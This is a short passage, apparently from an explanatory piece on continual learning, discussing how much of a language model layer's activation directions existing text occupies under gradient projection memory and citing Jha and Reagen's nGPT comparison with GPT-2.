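The wider layer has a larger share of free directions at both thresholds, but at 0.99 the text the model already handles would still take up nearly three-quarters of the layer's directions. This is an extrapolation from small models, and their covariance excludes the average input, which GPM would also protect.

Better training could lead a model to use more of its width, leaving fewer weak directions for later tasks. Jha and Reagen also tested nGPT, which keeps weights and activations at a fixed length. It predicted text better than a comparable GPT-2 model, and its activations were spread more evenly over the available directions.

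These measurements cover one broad body of text, so they show how much space a model's existing inputs occupy. The space left for later tasks also depends on how many new directions each task adds, and none of these papers measures that in a language model with billions of parameters.
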